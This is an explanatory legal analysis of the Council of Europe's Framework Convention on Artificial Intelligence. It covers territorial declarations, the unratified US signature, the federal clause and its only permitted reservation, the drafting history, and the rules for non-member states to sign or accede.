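Under the Union's declaration, the Convention will apply where the EU's founding treaties apply, under the conditions set out in them. That includes Réunion, the Azores and the Canary Islands, which are part of the EU but far from the European mainland. Greenland, the Faroe Islands and French Polynesia have ties to EU member states, but EU law does not apply to them in the ordinary way. The Union's ratification therefore leaves them largely or wholly outside the Convention, and neither Denmark nor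 France has joined on their behalf.

Ukraine used the article to exclude territory under temporary Russian occupation. Its declaration provides that the Convention will not apply there until the aggression has completely ended, Ukraine has recovered its territory and full control of its border, and constitutional order has returned to the occupied territory. Occupation is not among the drafters' examples, but it is a strong reason for exclusion because Ukraine cannot inspect an AI system in a hospital it does not control. The declaration names no regions, so the excluded area can change with the front line. It does not make clear whether the Convention would apply at once to a town that Ukraine recovered during the war, because the town would no longer be occupied but not all the conditions for ending the exclusion would have been met.

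## The United States and other non-European states: federal clause, reservations and accession

The United States signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. Of the three ratifications still needed for entry into force, only one can come from a non-member state such as the United States. Yet the United States had more influence on the text than almost any member state, and the rules on private companies and federal states suit it well.

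### The American signature

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews, reports that the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. US officials would accept binding rules on AI used by public authorities and their contractors, but not on AI used by other companies. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the administration could act only under existing law. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position, and as a result each Party can now choose how to address AI used by private companies.

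The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security more broadly than the EU did. Its negotiators argued that a government with a poor human rights record should not be able to join and then exempt its security services. They gave way because EU governments had not authorised the Commission to include national security.

In December 2024 Allison Peters, a State Department official, told a conference panel that both American parties shared the priorities behind the treaty, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024). But the Trump administration then rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had matched the American position in the talks. By November 2025 Hoxtell thought it "highly unlikely" that the United States would ratify under Trump, but cited only one interview for this.

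President Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), orders withdrawal from 66 bodies, including the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law for the Council of Europe. The AI Convention is not among the 66, but this is weak evidence that the administration supports it, because the review behind the memorandum covered treaties to which the United States was already a party and the president was still considering further findings.

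The administration has made no known statement about the signature itself, and neither president is known to have sent the Convention to the Senate. Ratification usually requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents have joined some treaties without the Senate on the basis that existing law was enough to carry them out, as Barack Obama did in 2013 with the Minamata Convention on mercury. A later president could try this with the AI Convention, but would probably face a dispute over whether existing law was enough.

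### What the signature requires

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but its governments have long accepted much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

A signatory has only a narrow duty before the treaty applies to it. If a US federal agency used AI to screen visa applications and gave applicants no way to complain, that would fall short of Article 14 of the AI Convention. It would not breach the duty of a signatory, however, because the agency could still introduce a complaints procedure once the treaty applied. Lawyers disagree about what would breach the duty. The clearest cases involve acts that a state cannot undo, such as destroying an object it has promised to hand over, and there are few such acts under a treaty about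 how governments regulate technology.

The duty ends once a signatory makes clear that it will not join. The United States did this in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court and in 2019 for the Arms Trade Treaty, each time in a short letter to the depositary. The Dutch government's treaty register shows no such letter for the AI Convention, so the duty probably still applies.

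### The federal clause

A state is normally responsible for its whole territory and all its public authorities. In 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do all it could to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while the Court heard Germany's case. The Court noted that the governor of Arizona had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day. Under ordinary treaty law, a federal government cannot excuse such a breach by saying that its constitution left the decision to one of its states.

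Article 33 of the Convention allows a federal state to reserve the right to take on obligations only so far as they fit the fundamental principles that govern relations between its central government and its constituent states. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters included this option because they wanted as many states as possible to join, and because some federal governments lack the constitutional power to make their constituent states comply.

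The central government remains fully bound even if it makes the reservation. This follows from the purpose of the clause, since a federal government cannot claim to lack power over its own departments. US immigration authorities, federal prisons and federal benefits agencies would have to meet the same standards as their counterparts in non-federal countries.

Under Article 33(2), the federal government must also inform the competent state authorities of the provisions that fall to them, "with its favourable opinion", and encourage them to act. It would breach this duty if it passed on the text without comment, but not if it sincerely recommended the text and every state refused to act.

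### A worked example

Suppose Ohio's parole board used an AI system to estimate each prisoner's risk of reoffending. Article 14 calls for measures to document such a system and to give the people affected enough information to contest its decisions. The obvious measure would be an Ohio statute requiring the board to disclose each prisoner's score and the main factors behind it.

Congress could not make Ohio pass that statute. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. United States* (1992) that Congress may not order a state to legislate, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that it may not order state officials to run a federal programme. Congress could offer Ohio money on condition that it changed its law, and federal courts could step in if the board violated the US Constitution. A treaty can widen the powers of Congress, as the Court held in 1920, but the Court has never accepted that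 a treaty lets Congress give orders to state legislatures.

If Ohio did nothing, the United States would be in breach of the Convention unless it had ratified with the reservation and the federal government had recommended the relevant provisions to Ohio. A federal prisoner assessed by the same software could have more protection than an Ohio state prisoner, because the reservation would not release the federal Bureau of Prisons from Article 14.

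The reservation's scope is less clear where Congress has the power to act but has traditionally left the field to the states, as it has with most insurance regulation since 1945. If the United States chose to apply the Convention's principles to private companies, it might try to use the reservation to exclude insurers that set prices with AI. The words "fundamental principles" in Article 33 suggest that it could not, because a policy that Congress could reverse at any time is hardly fundamental. But the explanatory report also accepts variations that result from "well-established domestic law and practice", which a government could cite to support the exclusion.

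### The Cybercrime Convention

The drafters had a precedent in Article 41, the federal clause of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention). When the United States ratified that convention in September 2006, it used the clause to reserve the right to assume its obligations under Chapter II, on criminal offences and investigative powers, in a manner consistent with its principles of federalism. Federal law already reached most computer crime, because most of it crosses state lines or involves the internet, so the reservation had only a small gap to cover. The main exception was a purely local offence, such as tampering with a computer that was not connected to any network.

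The wording of the two clauses is very similar, but the older one is stricter:

| | Cybercrime Convention, Article 41 | AI Convention, Article 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations that a federal state may limit | Chapter II only | Any in the Convention |
| Condition | The state can still co-operate with other parties under Chapter III | The Convention applies to the central government |
| Minimum standard | The state may not exclude or substantially diminish its duties under Chapter II | None stated |
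| Duty to recommend the provisions to constituent states | Yes | Yes |

The missing minimum standard matters more for AI than it would for computer crime. American states and local governments run most of the country's police forces, schools, courts and prisons, and they decide many claims for public benefits. Public uses of AI in these areas are among the most likely to affect people's rights. A US reservation under Article 33 could therefore leave much of American public-sector AI outside the country's obligations, whereas the 2006 reservation left out very little.

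One argument for the looser clause is that a minimum standard would have required the federal government to promise something it could not deliver. It could accept such a standard in the cybercrime treaty because federal criminal law covered most of that treaty's subject matter. Still, Article 33 could have required federal states to specify which obligations they were limiting or to report on what their constituent states had done, but it requires neither. The main check on the use of a reservation is that the Conference of the Parties may examine its effects.

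### How the rules developed

Negotiators added the federal clause late in the negotiations. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued that July, did not contain one. It had a sentence prohibiting all reservations, in square brackets to show that the negotiators had not agreed on it. A footnote said that reservations "should in principle not be necessary", but that the committee would return to the question as it examined the other chapters.

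The Council of Europe's next draft, published on 18 December 2023, kept the bracketed ban and the footnote. It also had a new Article 33, which read only "Federal clause (to be drafted)". By then the negotiators had evidently accepted that they needed such a clause, although it would contradict the ban as it stood.

They resolved this within about three months. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), which the Committee of Ministers' deputies sent to the Parliamentary Assembly on 20 March 2024, has both articles in almost their final form. Article 33 contains the federal clause, and Article 34 allows only the reservation under that clause.

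The drafting sessions were confidential, so it is impossible to tell who proposed the clause. The United States is the most likely candidate because the wording closely follows a clause it had already used, but Canada and Switzerland are also federal and had similar reasons to want one.

The negotiators probably found it easier to ban other reservations because they had written the main exemptions into the treaty. The December draft had three versions of the article on scope and four versions of an exemption for national security. By March they had settled both, and had also excluded national defence and most research on systems not yet in use from the treaty's scope. Governments concerned about these subjects no longer needed a reservation.

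### The only reservation

Under Article 34, a federal state makes the reservation by notifying the Secretary General in writing, either when it signs or when it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. If it makes the reservation at signature, the Vienna Convention requires it to confirm the reservation when it ratifies. A state that ratifies without the reservation cannot make it later. A state that has made the reservation can later withdraw it, and Article 36 provides for notice of the withdrawal.

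Only a state may make the reservation in Article 34, whereas the article on territory applies to "any State or the European Union". The Union therefore could not have limited its obligations on the ground that its 27 members control their own schools and police. A unitary state such as Japan cannot make the reservation either, because it has no constituent states whose powers the clause could protect.

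No signatory had made the reservation when it signed, and none of the declarations by the European Union, Norway and Ukraine concerns federalism. The United States, Canada and Switzerland can still make it when they ratify. Bosnia and Herzegovina may have made it when it ratified, but it is debatable whether the country is a federal state. The Convention does not define the term, and the country's constitution does not call it a federation, but its two Entities have more autonomy than the regions of many states that call themselves federations.

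Canada may have a stronger case for the reservation than the United States. Its provinces control health care and education, and in 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, ruled that the federal parliament cannot legislate in provincial fields merely because a treaty requires it. If a province used AI to assign hospital places, the federal government could not impose the Convention's safeguards on it by an ordinary statute.

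### The eleven negotiating states

Article 30(1) opens the Convention for signature to the eleven non-member states that took part in drafting it. They need no invitation, and the article sets no deadline. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed.

The other six (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) can still sign, even after the Convention enters into force. They cannot accede, because Article 31 reserves accession for states that did not take part in the drafting. Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs, Brendan Dowling, praised the Convention at the December 2024 panel, but his government has not signed it. In Argentina, De Loredo, Antola and colleagues (2024) proposed a non-binding declaration in the Chamber of Deputies urging the government to sign.

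None of the four signatories besides the United States has ratified:

- **Canada**, which reported in April 2026 that it was trying to speed up ratification, normally puts a treaty before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days first. At the December 2024 panel David Fairchild, a Canadian official, described Canada as "quite advanced" in its own AI legislation, but the main bill lapsed a few weeks later when the prime minister suspended parliament.
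- **Israel**, which reported similar efforts, has one of the lightest procedures, because the cabinet can ratify most treaties after laying them before parliament, the Knesset, for two weeks.
- **Japan** has announced no date for ratification, which would normally require the approval of its parliament, the Diet.
- **Uruguay** was the first Latin American signatory, as the Council of Europe announced in September 2025. President Luis Lacalle Pou had authorised the signature in a resolution published by the Presidencia de Uruguay. He left office in March 2025, so the plan survived a change of government. Ratification needs the approval of the legislature, and there is no sign yet that the government has asked for it.

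The cybercrime treaty gives some idea of how long ratification might take. Canada, Japan and the United States signed it on the day it opened in November 2001. The United States ratified after almost five years, Japan after more than ten and Canada after more than thirteen. They could move faster this time, because they had to adapt their criminal law before ratifying the cybercrime treaty and the AI Convention leaves more room to rely on existing law. Still, their record is a reason not to count on early ratification by any of them.

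A non-member that becomes a Party must also help pay for the Conference of the Parties. Under Article 23(7), that state and the Committee of Ministers agree on the amount. For member states, the Council of Europe's ordinary budget covers the cost.

### Joining by invitation

All other non-member states can accede only after the Convention has entered into force and the Committee of Ministers has invited them. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea have shown interest in becoming observers. Observer status would let them follow the Council of Europe's work on AI but would not give them the right to sign.

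Article 31 sets three voting requirements for inviting a state to join the Convention. Suppose the Convention entered into force with the European Union, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Norway, Moldova and Canada as its first Parties, and Brazil then asked to join.

1. All five Parties would have to consent. Canada and the Union would each have a veto here, although neither has a seat in the Committee of Ministers.
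2. The Committee would have to approve the invitation by the majority in Article 20.d of the Council of Europe's Statute. This means two-thirds of the votes cast and more than half of all 46 members, or at least 24. If 40 governments voted, Brazil would need 27 votes. If only 30 did, it would need 24, although 20 would be two-thirds.
3. Within the Committee, the representatives of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Norway and Moldova would all have to vote in favour.

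Moldova alone could block Brazil's invitation without giving a reason, even if the other 45 governments in the Committee supported it. For Parties with a seat in the Committee, the third requirement largely repeats the first but gives them a second chance to object.

If all the votes were in Brazil's favour, it could deposit an instrument of accession at any time. A deposit on 10 April 2028 would make it a Party on 1 August 2028. Brazil is a federation, so it could make the federal reservation when it deposited the instrument.

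Any state may ask to join the Convention, but no state outside the Council of Europe and the group of eleven has a right to join. Some descriptions of the treaty make these rules sound less strict. When Canada and Japan signed, the Council of Europe announced that countries from all over the world would be eligible to join after entry into force, and Hoxtell calls the Convention "universally open to accession".

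In practice the veto may not keep many countries out. The Cybercrime Convention also requires the unanimous consent of its parties before the Committee can invite a new state, and it now has about 80 parties, including Brazil, Chile and Ghana, which joined by accession. But the AI Convention deals more directly with how governments treat their own citizens, so its Parties may be more selective about whom they invite.

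The veto also addresses part of the national security concern that American negotiators raised. China took no part in the drafting, so it could join only if every Party agreed. But the United States has no vote in the Committee of Ministers, and until it ratifies the Convention, it will have no say in which states the Parties admit.
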